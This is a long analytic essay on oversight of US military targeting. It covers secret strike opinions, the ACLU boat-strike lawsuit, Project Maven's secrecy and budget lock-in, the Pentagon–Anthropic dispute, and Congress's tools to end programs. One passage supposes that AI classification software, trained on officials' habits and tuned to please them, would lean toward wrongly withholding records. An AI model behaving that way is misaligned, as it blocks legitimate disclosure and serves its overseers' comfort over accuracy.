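Three of these documents stayed secret for most of a presidential term. Whether an election fell during the delay also matters. The al-Awlaki opinion was still secret when Obama won reelection in 2012, and Trump's 2017 strike rules were still secret when he lost in 2020. Biden had already suspended the 2017 rules when they came out, so nobody could use the text to argue for changing them. The 2013 rules came out three months before the 2016 presidential election, in which Obama could not run. Voters had not seen the boat-strike opinion by the midterm elections of November 2026.

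The table somewhat understates how much people knew. Obama's White House published a short summary of the 2013 rules within a day, including the standard of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Reporters often learned the main points early. The New York Times described the Venezuela opinion on January 6, three days after the raid and a week before the release, according to a records request from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL, 2026). But a summary leaves out the exceptions and definitions, which can matter more in strike rules than the main standard.

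Governments seem more willing to release their predecessors' secrets than their own. Biden's officials published Trump's rules about three months after taking office. They kept Biden's rules secret until the ACLU and The New York Times sued, and released them about three months after the ACLU filed its complaint. The suits over Trump's rules had taken more than three years. In both cases, somebody had to know the rules existed and pay lawyers to ask for them. In the ACLU's response to the 2023 release, Brett Max Kaufman complained that "it should not require lawsuits" to bring killing policies to light.

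The public still has no text of the directive Hegseth signed in February 2025.

### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Its fullest recent explanation is the Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the opening brief in the boat-strike case. The brief relies on a sworn statement by Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, that the opinion contains details of current operations, including targeting decisions and military equipment. An enemy that knew these details could develop countermeasures or change its behavior.

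Matthews also warned that disclosure could endanger sources. If an informant supplied a fact that only a few people knew, even the date on which the United States learned it might identify the informant, who could then be imprisoned or killed. Foreign governments that share intelligence in confidence might stop if the United States published it.

Similar reasoning applies to AI. Militants who knew what weather made Maven's current model fail could wait for it before moving, so the military has an obvious interest in hiding the weakness until engineers fix it. But a legislator could judge from the same information whether the software is fit to use.

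Strike rules are harder to publish safely. Fighters who know that the military needs near certainty that a strike won't harm civilians might deliberately stay close to them. Obama's White House published the standard despite this risk and continued the strikes, so it presumably considered the risk acceptable.

The Justice Department also argues that secrecy protects candor. Ryan Watzel, the Office of Legal Counsel lawyer who swore to the history of the opinion, said that officials who feared disclosure might ask for less detailed oral advice, or not ask at all. Oral advice would be worse for democratic review, because a later administration cannot read and withdraw advice that nobody wrote down. However, the office already publishes many of its significant opinions, and agencies have not stopped asking for them.

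The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for facts than for legal reasoning. The appeals court in New York drew roughly that line in the al-Awlaki case in 2014. It let the government keep operational details secret but ordered the release of the legal analysis, because senior officials had discussed it in public and the government had confirmed that a leaked white paper was genuine. The leak therefore informed the public directly and also helped secure the analysis's release.

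Courts do not always order disclosure. In 2019 the same appeals court let the government withhold an entire opinion about a once-secret surveillance program, because it found that officials had neither adopted the opinion publicly nor waived its protection. Courts tend to decide these cases based on how much officials have already said, which has little to do with how much voters need the text.

### The boat-strike lawsuit

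The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, requested the opinion on October 15, 2025. CNN had already reported some of its contents, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* (2025). The request also describes how, in October, the attorney general would not confirm that the opinion existed, but a nominee for an Army post confirmed it the same day.

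The groups sued on December 9. They had also requested Trump's July 2025 directive and any unclassified summaries. The government withheld the directive in full and produced one record in response to the request for summaries. The groups later limited their challenge to the opinion, so a victory would still leave the directive secret.

The government cited three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

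- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Matthews said that parts of the opinion were Secret or Top Secret, and that some of the extra controls on access to it were themselves classified.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case intelligence sources and methods. The government does not have to show that releasing it would do any harm.
- Exemption 5 covers documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government claimed a privilege for internal deliberation, another for lawyers' advice to clients, and a third for communications with the president and close advisers.

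The presidential privilege is the broadest of these because it covers whole documents, including the facts in them and material written after the decision. *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that the two sides had narrowed their dispute over two of the exemptions enough to make a redacted release possible in theory. The presidential privilege could still block the entire release.

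At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer asked why the government had published similar opinions, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026). The question is awkward for the department, which had redacted the secrets in the Venezuela opinion within three weeks. The department could answer that the Venezuela raid was over when it published that opinion, whereas the boat strikes are continuing. That is a good reason to redact operational details, but a weaker reason to withhold the legal argument.

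On September 30, Engelmayer rejected the deliberative and attorney-client privileges because the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "working law", and an agency may not keep a body of secret law. But he held that the presidential privilege had covered the opinion when the office wrote it and might still protect all of it.

The government can lose that privilege if it circulates a document beyond the president's close advisers for reasons other than advising the president. There was little evidence on whether this had happened. Testimony by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that people in the military used the opinion. Matthews replied that only a limited number of senior Pentagon leaders and their lawyers had seen the department's copy. The Justice Department added that only four physical copies existed, one of them at the Pentagon.

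Engelmayer thought Matthews's statement raised more questions than it answered. In a passage that ABC News quotes, he wrote that needing to know the legal limits of an operation does not make a commander a presidential adviser. He gave the government 14 days to hand over the opinion for private review, along with a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, when and why. He ordered the government to show the opinion only to him, although Kalmbacher's article on the decision begins by saying that he had ordered the administration to reveal its justification.

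The government gave Engelmayer the opinion but resisted providing the list. On October 8 it asked him to reconsider, and he paused the order while he considered the request. The government argued that sharing a document within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that forcing the branch to identify who had read it would violate the separation of powers. Engelmayer called both arguments baseless on October 27. He pointed out that the list would have given the government a "straightforward path to victory" if its account was true.

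Its reluctance might mean that more people had read the opinion than it had suggested. It could equally have wanted to avoid a precedent that would make later presidents name everyone who reads their lawyers' advice.

On November 10 the government filed a second declaration from Watzel and another brief. Engelmayer issued an order about the declaration on November 17, and the government answered the next day, according to the case documents listed in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. On November 20 the ACLU replied that the new filings only "reinforce what was already apparent", that the privilege does not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). Engelmayer does not appear to have ruled by early December.

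A ruling for the ACLU might not end the case. Engelmayer focused on Exemption 5 in September, so he may still have to decide which classified passages the government can black out. The government could also appeal.

The legal test also gives the government a perverse incentive to keep the opinion away from the people who carry out the strikes, because doing so protects the privilege. Engelmayer noted that a commander could faithfully follow the opinion without having read it, if someone else passed on its conclusions. A government that wants to keep its reasoning secret is therefore safest if it lets very few people read the opinion and tells everyone else its conclusions. Military lawyers further down the chain of command would then have trouble spotting a mistake in the opinion, and a court might let the text stay secret even after finding that it was the working law of the whole campaign.

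### What members of Congress may see

Members of Congress and their staffs gained access to the boat-strike opinion in mid-November 2025, about ten weeks after it was signed. This was fast by past standards. Obama gave the intelligence committees access to the al-Awlaki opinions in February 2013, days after the white paper leaked and more than a year after the strike that killed al-Awlaki.

One senator who read the boat-strike opinion said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", a remark quoted on the ACLU's page about the case. Voters and other outsiders can't check that claim, and they would be equally unable to check it if a supporter of the strikes read the opinion and called it careful and narrow.

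Members of Congress can say what they think of a secret document in general terms, but quoting it is much riskier. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a floor speech, but doesn't give them the same protection when they talk to a reporter. Their own chamber can also punish them for revealing secrets, in theory even by expulsion, and the administration could respond by showing Congress less. The Senate intelligence committee can formally vote to disclose something over the president's objection, but that requires a majority, which a single worried senator does not have.

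In 2011, Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He could not tell them what the interpretation was because it was classified. Most people found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked information about the NSA's phone records program. The committee had known about the program for years, but Congress ended it only after the public found out.

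Legislators also tend to get access piecemeal. Senior officials were due to brief the intelligence committees on the boat strikes on the day the ACLU sued, according to the Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion*. The defense bill then before Congress proposed cutting Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over unedited footage of every strike. Legislators who have to bargain for footage are poorly placed to judge whether the military identified the crews correctly.

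Openness with Congress can also hurt the government in court. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, testified in July 2026 that the administration had been "transparent" with Congress about the legal basis for the strikes. The next day the ACLU (2026) told Engelmayer that the testimony helped prove the government had adopted the opinion's reasoning, and so could no longer treat it as private advice. The argument is reasonable, but if courts accept it, officials will have another reason to tell Congress as little as they can.

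### Counting the dead

Obama's July 2016 executive order on civilian casualties required the director of national intelligence to publish each year the number of strikes outside war zones and estimates of how many fighters and civilians they had killed. The figures covered the whole government, so they included CIA strikes, which officials would not otherwise discuss. The figures were crude, but they gave outsiders an official count to dispute.

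In March 2019 Trump revoked that section and left in place the rest of the order, which mostly concerns precautions and investigations. His White House called the reports superfluous because a 2017 law already required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its own operations, but that law did not cover the CIA.

Revoking the reporting requirement in 2019 probably had little practical effect, because the CIA's main drone campaign, in Pakistan, had ended the year before. But if a president restarted such a campaign, no public report would have to mention it. The requirement had lasted less than three years, and the president needed only a signature to revoke it. The law on military casualties would be harder for a president to remove.

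Officials can also withhold casualty figures without classifying anything or revoking an order, as Africa Command did in 2025. In the boat campaign, the military announces how many people each strike killed but has published very little about who they were. A court may learn more about a few of them, because the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights have also sued on behalf of two families from Trinidad and Tobago, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026).

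### Secrecy around AI targeting

The public can find out even less about AI targeting. Project Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests since soon after the Google protests of 2018, according to Kraus. The plaintiffs in the boat-strike case could at least make the government defend each reason for withholding a document, but a reporter has much less to challenge when a whole project is exempt.

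Voters can see that the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, a category that presumably includes Maven, but they cannot tell how much of that would go to Maven or whether its share is growing.

Manson's book made much of the project's history public anyway, and Kraus found it hard to understand how Manson had learned so much. But the book came out in 2026, about eight years after the special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first software around the end of 2017. A detailed account of that failure took twice as long to appear as the al-Awlaki opinion took.

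Officials have been fairly open about what Maven does well, and have said how many targets it helped to strike in Iran. But they have not published the inquiry into the school strike in Minab or any current accuracy figures. Each decision might be defensible, but together they leave voters with almost no official information about the system's mistakes, even though they hear a lot about its speed.

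In November 2026, the office that manages the Maven Smart System became harder to follow, apparently without anyone classifying anything. Trump had ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website dropped the names of most of its leaders and basic details of its structure and priorities. The leadership page now lists only Cameron Stanley and a deputy, Andy Mapes.

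Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon had named Colonel Molly Solsbury to the job by early August, but an anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer held it and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, said reorganizing was normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

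The gaps could be temporary, since the office was still changing the site when Vincent wrote, and Stanley had promised that existing programs would continue uninterrupted. A vacancy would also explain why nobody would name the director. But an enemy would probably gain little from the name of an official whose predecessors the Pentagon had announced. Without the name, a legislator or reporter with a question about the software's errors does not know whom to ask. And because the office never had to claim an exemption to change its own website, a judge has no decision to review.

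The Pentagon concedes that it classifies too much. In an August 2026 notice to companies, it said that hundreds of officials make classification decisions with outdated software, that error rates are high and over-classification is frequent, and that there is a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). One person reading a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 1,200 years to finish the backlog.

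In October, Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI classification software to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the single reference for all of the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labeling mistakes but could also produce them faster. He also worried that an enemy might piece together a secret from many individually harmless documents.

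The Pentagon could make far more material public if it used software to clear the backlog. But the software could also repeat the over-cautious habits of the officials whose decisions it learned from, and apply them to records about the military's other AI systems. The outcome will depend largely on what the Pentagon counts as an error. Officials may be investigated for wrongly releasing a secret but usually hear nothing about wrongly withholding a document, so a system tuned to please them would also lean towards withholding.

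## Whether contracts and dependence make a program hard to end

A president with full access to classified information about the Maven Smart System might still find it hard to give up. Each year the military spends more on the system, trains more people to use it and retires more of the software it replaces. These obstacles to switching would remain even if voters wanted the program gone, so they may lock the military into it. The best evidence of how large they are comes from the departures of two suppliers, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026.

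### Contracts and budget lines

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir that would take Project Maven's AI tools to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The ceiling was $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised it to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*). The ceiling caps what the government may order but doesn't commit it to spending that much, and federal agencies can usually end a contract early for their own convenience. The contract alone therefore does fairly little to lock the government in.

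The budget matters more. The Pentagon pays for Maven licenses from a budget line called Mission Command Applications, on which it planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, over eight times the 2026 figure, and it plans to request more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. In budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, officials attributed the increase to the move "from rapidly deployed product to program of record". Feinberg also wrote in a March 2026 memo, reported by Bloomberg, that the new status would bring "stable funding".

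Figures for Maven are easy to mix up, and some press reports have turned $1.3 billion into $13 billion.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Nearly $1.3 billion | Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven through 2029: the original $480 million plus up to $795 million added in 2025 |
| More than $1.5 billion | The fiscal 2027 request to expand access to Maven |
| More than $2 billion | The fiscal 2027 request for the whole Mission Command Applications line |
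| $2.3 billion | The fiscal 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles |
| Up to $10 billion | A separate ten-year Army agreement with Palantir for data and software |
| $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's entire fiscal 2026 portfolio for AI and autonomy, including drones |

The $795 million and $10 billion figures come from a Military.com article, *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. The $2.3 billion figure comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, and the $13.4 billion figure comes from Lugo and Davis (2026), *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*. The one-year request to expand access to Maven is larger than Palantir's five-year contract ceiling. If Congress grants the request and most of the money goes to Palantir, the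 Pentagon will have to raise the ceiling again or use another contract.

Program-of-record status could also keep Maven going after better software exists. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that older programs of record too often delivered tools that were already obsolete, and that such programs are built for scale but not for speed. He also described making Maven a program of record. He hopes to extend this kind of AI-enabled warfare to the department's more than three million people, about 30 times the number who now use Maven.

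### Users, data and older systems

The Army is building Maven into its schools. Senior instructors are developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. If a replacement needed a course of the same length, retraining 100,000 users would take one working day each, which the military could easily spare. Soldiers would need much longer to relearn what years of exercises had taught them, such as when to distrust the algorithms.

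Giving up the older systems is probably a bigger obstacle. The U.S. Army expects Maven to automate tasks that soldiers used to do in systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment. European Command is replacing its old shared map of the battlefield with Maven, according to Stanley. The Marine Corps has ordered units to use a new app for situation reports, and DefenseScoop reports that the app will be part of Maven. If nobody maintains the older tools, a commander who wants to stop using Maven will have nothing to go back to. But a president could order the military to switch off only the targeting functions and leave the maps and reports running, which would be far easier than removing the whole platform.

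Maven also sorts the data it receives into a common structure, called an ontology, that many applications can share, according to a Wikipedia article on *Project Maven*. A competitor could take in the same drone video and radar feeds, but it would probably have to rebuild the links between them and every procedure that relies on those links. The 2027 budget would also pay other companies to build applications on Maven. This would make each application easier to replace, but give the military another reason to keep the platform.

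Allies' use of Maven also makes it harder to end. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that NATO declared its own version fully operational in June 2026. An American president who dropped the platform would therefore also make it harder to share a picture of the battlefield with European forces.

### Google's exit

In 2018 Google declined to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. CSIS reports that Palantir stepped in shortly afterward and has been the project's main industry partner since. Maven's founder, Drew Cukor, already knew the company from Afghanistan, where its software had gained 250 users within eight weeks, according to Lawfare.

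The departure may have slowed Maven, as one team member later complained, but the project kept spreading. Maven could absorb the loss because it was still small and no headquarters depended on it to fight a war.

The protesters changed who did the work, but the Pentagon continued it. They also opened the way for a company that has since made military software a large part of its business. Google later returned to military work, and by 2026 it had agreed to supply its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS.

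### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was much harder to replace because its model, Claude, was the only advanced language model the Pentagon had on those networks. The dispute has produced an unusually detailed public record, most of it in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted the terms at first, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, it told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

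Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Hegseth maintained that no vendor would hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

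The Pentagon's democratic argument is reasonable, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. An officer who had to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation would not be fully in command. But requiring that use be "lawful" gives voters less control than it seems to, because the government can decide in secret what the law allows, as it did with the boat strikes.

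On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

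The Iran war began the next day, and the military reportedly used Claude in it through Maven, even though the Pentagon had just declared the company behind Claude a security risk. It probably did so because it had no substitute ready. This is some of the clearest public evidence of an American AI program being locked in to a supplier, although the lock-in turned out to be temporary.

### The court rulings

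Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech and denied it a fair process. The law before her concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she held that Anthropic was not one. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Lin also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close here".

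The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic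 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Neither court required the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so the litigation is about how severely the government may punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. If the designation stands, few companies with other government-related business will want to insist on similar limits.

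### How far the replacement has gone

The Pentagon could not switch to another model immediately, because the department and its cloud providers test a new model's security and evaluate how it responds to realistic tasks before the department approves it for classified systems. By April, generals were calling small AI companies they had previously overlooked, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

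A March 5 memo gave the military 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, Michael said about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven had switched "months ago", which suggests that the switch took less than five months. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

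Both men have reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael wanted to show that the Pentagon did not need Anthropic, and Sankar sells a platform that is supposed to work with any model. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but the Pentagon has not published a comparison of the models' mistakes or said what the replacement cost. The engineering and testing must have taken a good deal of paid work, some of it during a war, but outsiders can't tell how much.

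Replacing Claude was much easier than replacing Palantir would be. Claude answered questions inside Palantir's platform, which stayed in place, so most users could keep their maps, data and procedures. Nobody has tried to remove the platform. The dispute may have strengthened Palantir's position, because its software let the Pentagon change models without rebuilding the rest of the system.

### Programs the Pentagon has dropped

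The Pentagon does cancel large programs. In 2019, under Trump, it awarded Microsoft a cloud computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and Biden's Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It later divided the work among four companies. JEDI had strong support in the department, but hardly anyone was using it yet, so cancelling it did not take away a working tool.

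The Army had more trouble ending WIN-T, a network that connects command posts and units in the field. In 2017 it decided to stop buying the newer version, partly because it feared that a capable enemy could disrupt the network. Nearly a decade later, units still use WIN-T equipment. The Army's fiscal 2027 request includes $3.8 billion for an effort meant to replace it, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army could stop buying the network fairly quickly, but units had to keep using it until there was a replacement.

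Maven's growth is also evidence against permanent lock-in. The systems it displaced had budgets, trained users and suppliers too, and the military gave them up once it had software it preferred. A better product could plausibly displace Maven, but it would do the same job, so the military would still be using AI for targeting.

On this evidence, how hard a program is to end seems to depend more on how many people rely on it than on the size of its contract. By that measure, Maven was easiest to end before 2020, when it was one more tool for watching video and few people outside the Pentagon paid attention to it.

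### Keeping models replaceable

Michael said in September that depending on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any company can fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon now plans to use several models. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes going further and designing military systems so that no supplier's model is essential.

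In the proposed design, models from different companies produce answers in a common format. State-owned software assigns each task to a model, applies the rules on use, and sends serious cases to a person. The military can keep a particular version of a model or return to an older one, and can operate in a reduced mode if no model is available. Before buying a system, officials would check whether the mission could continue if a supplier withdrew, changed its policies or failed certification.

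Wei and Shu's proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it. They are also promoting their own framework, whose inner workings they keep secret. But the check is useful. Maven has now passed it for Claude, after a delay of some months, but might well fail it for Palantir, whose platform does much of the coordinating that Wei and Shu want the state to own.

The Pentagon's buying rules give officials little help with this. Lugo and Davis took a hypothetical AI program and an ordinary software program through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software. The rules covered frequent updates and general cybersecurity reasonably well, but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model came to behave as it does, deciding when to retrain it, and noticing when its performance declines. Other Pentagon documents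 fill some of these gaps, but each program office has to find them and work out how they apply.

Lugo and Davis studied the written rules, so some offices may do better in practice. Still, the gaps in the rules would make it harder to change suppliers. If an office has not recorded what data a detection model was trained on and how often it was wrong, it can't easily tell whether a cheaper competitor is better or worse. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway specifically for AI, with these requirements built into the documents every program must already produce.

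Making suppliers easier to replace would give elected leaders more control over them, but it would also weaken a check on those leaders. Anthropic's refusal had some force because the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly, and it brought a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons into public view. If the military could switch models within hours, voters might never learn that a company had objected.

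## Whether Congress can stop or reshape a program

Congress can end a program by outlawing it or refusing to fund it, whereas a supplier can only withhold its own product. How well this works depends a good deal on what happens when legislators fail to agree. If the law authorizing a program has no end date, it stays in force during a deadlock and the program can continue. But funding runs out, so a deadlock can also delay a program that nobody meant to stop.

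### Repealing the authorizations for war

Congress passed the 2001 authorization three days after the September 11 attacks. Representative Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against it and spent much of the next two decades trying to repeal it. In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee adopted her repeal amendment, but Republican leaders removed it before the full House could vote. Two years later a Democratic House passed a spending bill that included a similar repeal, but negotiators dropped the repeal from the final law. The Senate has shown less interest, setting aside one repeal by 61 votes to 36 in 2017 and rejecting another by 86 to 9 in 2023.

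Congress eventually repealed the separate 2002 authorization for the war in Iraq. The House voted 268 to 161 for repeal in 2021 and the Senate voted 66 to 30 for it in 2023, but neither bill became law because both chambers must pass a bill within the same two-year Congress. Supporters later got the repeal into the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which also repealed the 1991 Gulf War authorization. The House passed that act 312 to 112, the Senate passed it 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, 2025, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*.

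Congress repealed the Iraq authorization 23 years after passing it, when very little still depended on it. Trump's first administration had cited it to justify killing Soleimani in 2020, but had also cited the president's constitutional powers. The 2001 authorization still supports the strikes in Somalia, so repealing it would force a president to stop them or find another legal basis. After the boat strikes, that basis would probably be the president's constitutional powers. A law denying money for strikes in a particular country would be harder to argue around.

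### Votes to stop the fighting

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not approved, and it lets members force a vote on ending them sooner. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot bind the executive without sending the measure to the president, so a resolution now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto before it has clear legal force.

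The table gives some of the main votes under Trump, with votes for ending the fighting first.

| When | Subject | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | US support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen | 54–46 | 247–175 | Trump vetoed it |
| Early 2020 | Iran | 55–45 | 227–186 | Trump vetoed it |
| June 2025 | Iran | 47–53 | | Failed |
| October 2025 | Boat strikes | 48–51 | | Failed |
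| November 2025 | Venezuela | 49–51 | | Failed |
| December 2025 | Boat strikes | | 210–216 | Failed |
| December 2025 | Venezuela | | 211–213 | Failed |
| January 2026 | Venezuela | 52–47 to take it up | 215–215 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Iran | 47–53 | 212–219 | Failed |

Several of these votes were close. On the boat strikes, a switch by two senators would have reversed the Senate result, and a switch by four representatives would have reversed the House result. But Trump would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution, and even the 52 senators who voted to take up the Venezuela measure were 15 short of the number needed to override a veto.

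Five Republican senators sided with the Democrats in that Venezuela vote, days after the raid that captured Maduro. Trump attacked them publicly, and the administration assured them that no American troops remained in the country. Two of the five changed their votes the following week, and the vice president broke a tie to set the resolution aside. One of the two, Todd Young of Indiana, said the administration had committed to asking Congress before any major operation there. The first vote probably produced this small concession, though nobody can enforce it.

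Failed votes are still better evidence of consent than silence. Goldsmith's argument that governments choose continuity was weakest on targeted killing, because Congress had hardly ever voted on it. By 2026 most members had voted on the boat strikes, and voters could hold them accountable. But the votes split almost entirely by party, so they may reflect loyalty to a president more than members' views of the strikes.

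None of these resolutions would have affected the Maven Smart System much, because they concern where the United States fights. Congress has no similar way to force a quick vote on the software the military uses to fight.

### Refusing the money

Total Information Awareness is the best-known surveillance program that Congress has defunded. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began it in 2002 to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for signs of terrorist plots. Newspaper coverage that November alarmed the public. In February 2003 Congress restricted the program's use against Americans and demanded a report, and in September it cut off the money and closed the office in charge. The closure came about ten months after the coverage, much faster than anything Congress has done about drones.

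But the law exempted certain analysis tools for foreign intelligence, which it described only in a classified annex. The journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal in 2006 that two of the program's main parts had moved to an NSA research group under new names. Congress had therefore ended one version of the program and knowingly paid for pieces of another, while most voters had reason to think all of it was over.

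If Congress cut off money for "the Maven Smart System", the Pentagon could plausibly run the same models inside another product, since renaming and moving software is much easier than hiding an airbase. To prevent this, a ban would need to describe what the software does, such as proposing people as targets, and apply to every agency.

Congress unintentionally slowed Maven in 2022 by missing the deadline for the yearly budget. The Pentagon was moving parts of the project to its Chief Digital and AI Office at the time. Congress passed a stopgap law that kept spending level until mid-December and did not fund new steps such as the move. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, called this "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition", as Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*. Congress passed a full budget that December,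 and the reorganization went ahead.

Congress can also use its control of funding to get information out of the Pentagon. The threat to Hegseth's travel budget over the boat-strike footage worked, according to The Washington Times (2025), and he was due to provide the footage to the armed services committees on December 17, 2025. Threatening a secretary's travel is evidently less politically risky than threatening a weapons program, which could get members blamed for a later attack.

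### The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defense policy bill with its first detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Today traced most of them to the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language, so it had some bipartisan support.

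| Subject | What the committee's text would require | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | People use "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for force | What is appropriate remains open to interpretation |
| Intervention | Operators can supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control if it fails | A person may not have time to react |
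| Records | The system keeps the data and logic behind its choice of targets | Investigators have to be able to get the records |
| Testing | The independent testing office checks that systems work in realistic conditions | The Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds |
| Incidents | A repository collects failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Units have to report their own mistakes |
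| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide to launch or detonate one | AI could still help choose nuclear targets |
| People in the United States | The military may not use AI to track or profile them | The protections are less specific than in rival Democratic bills |

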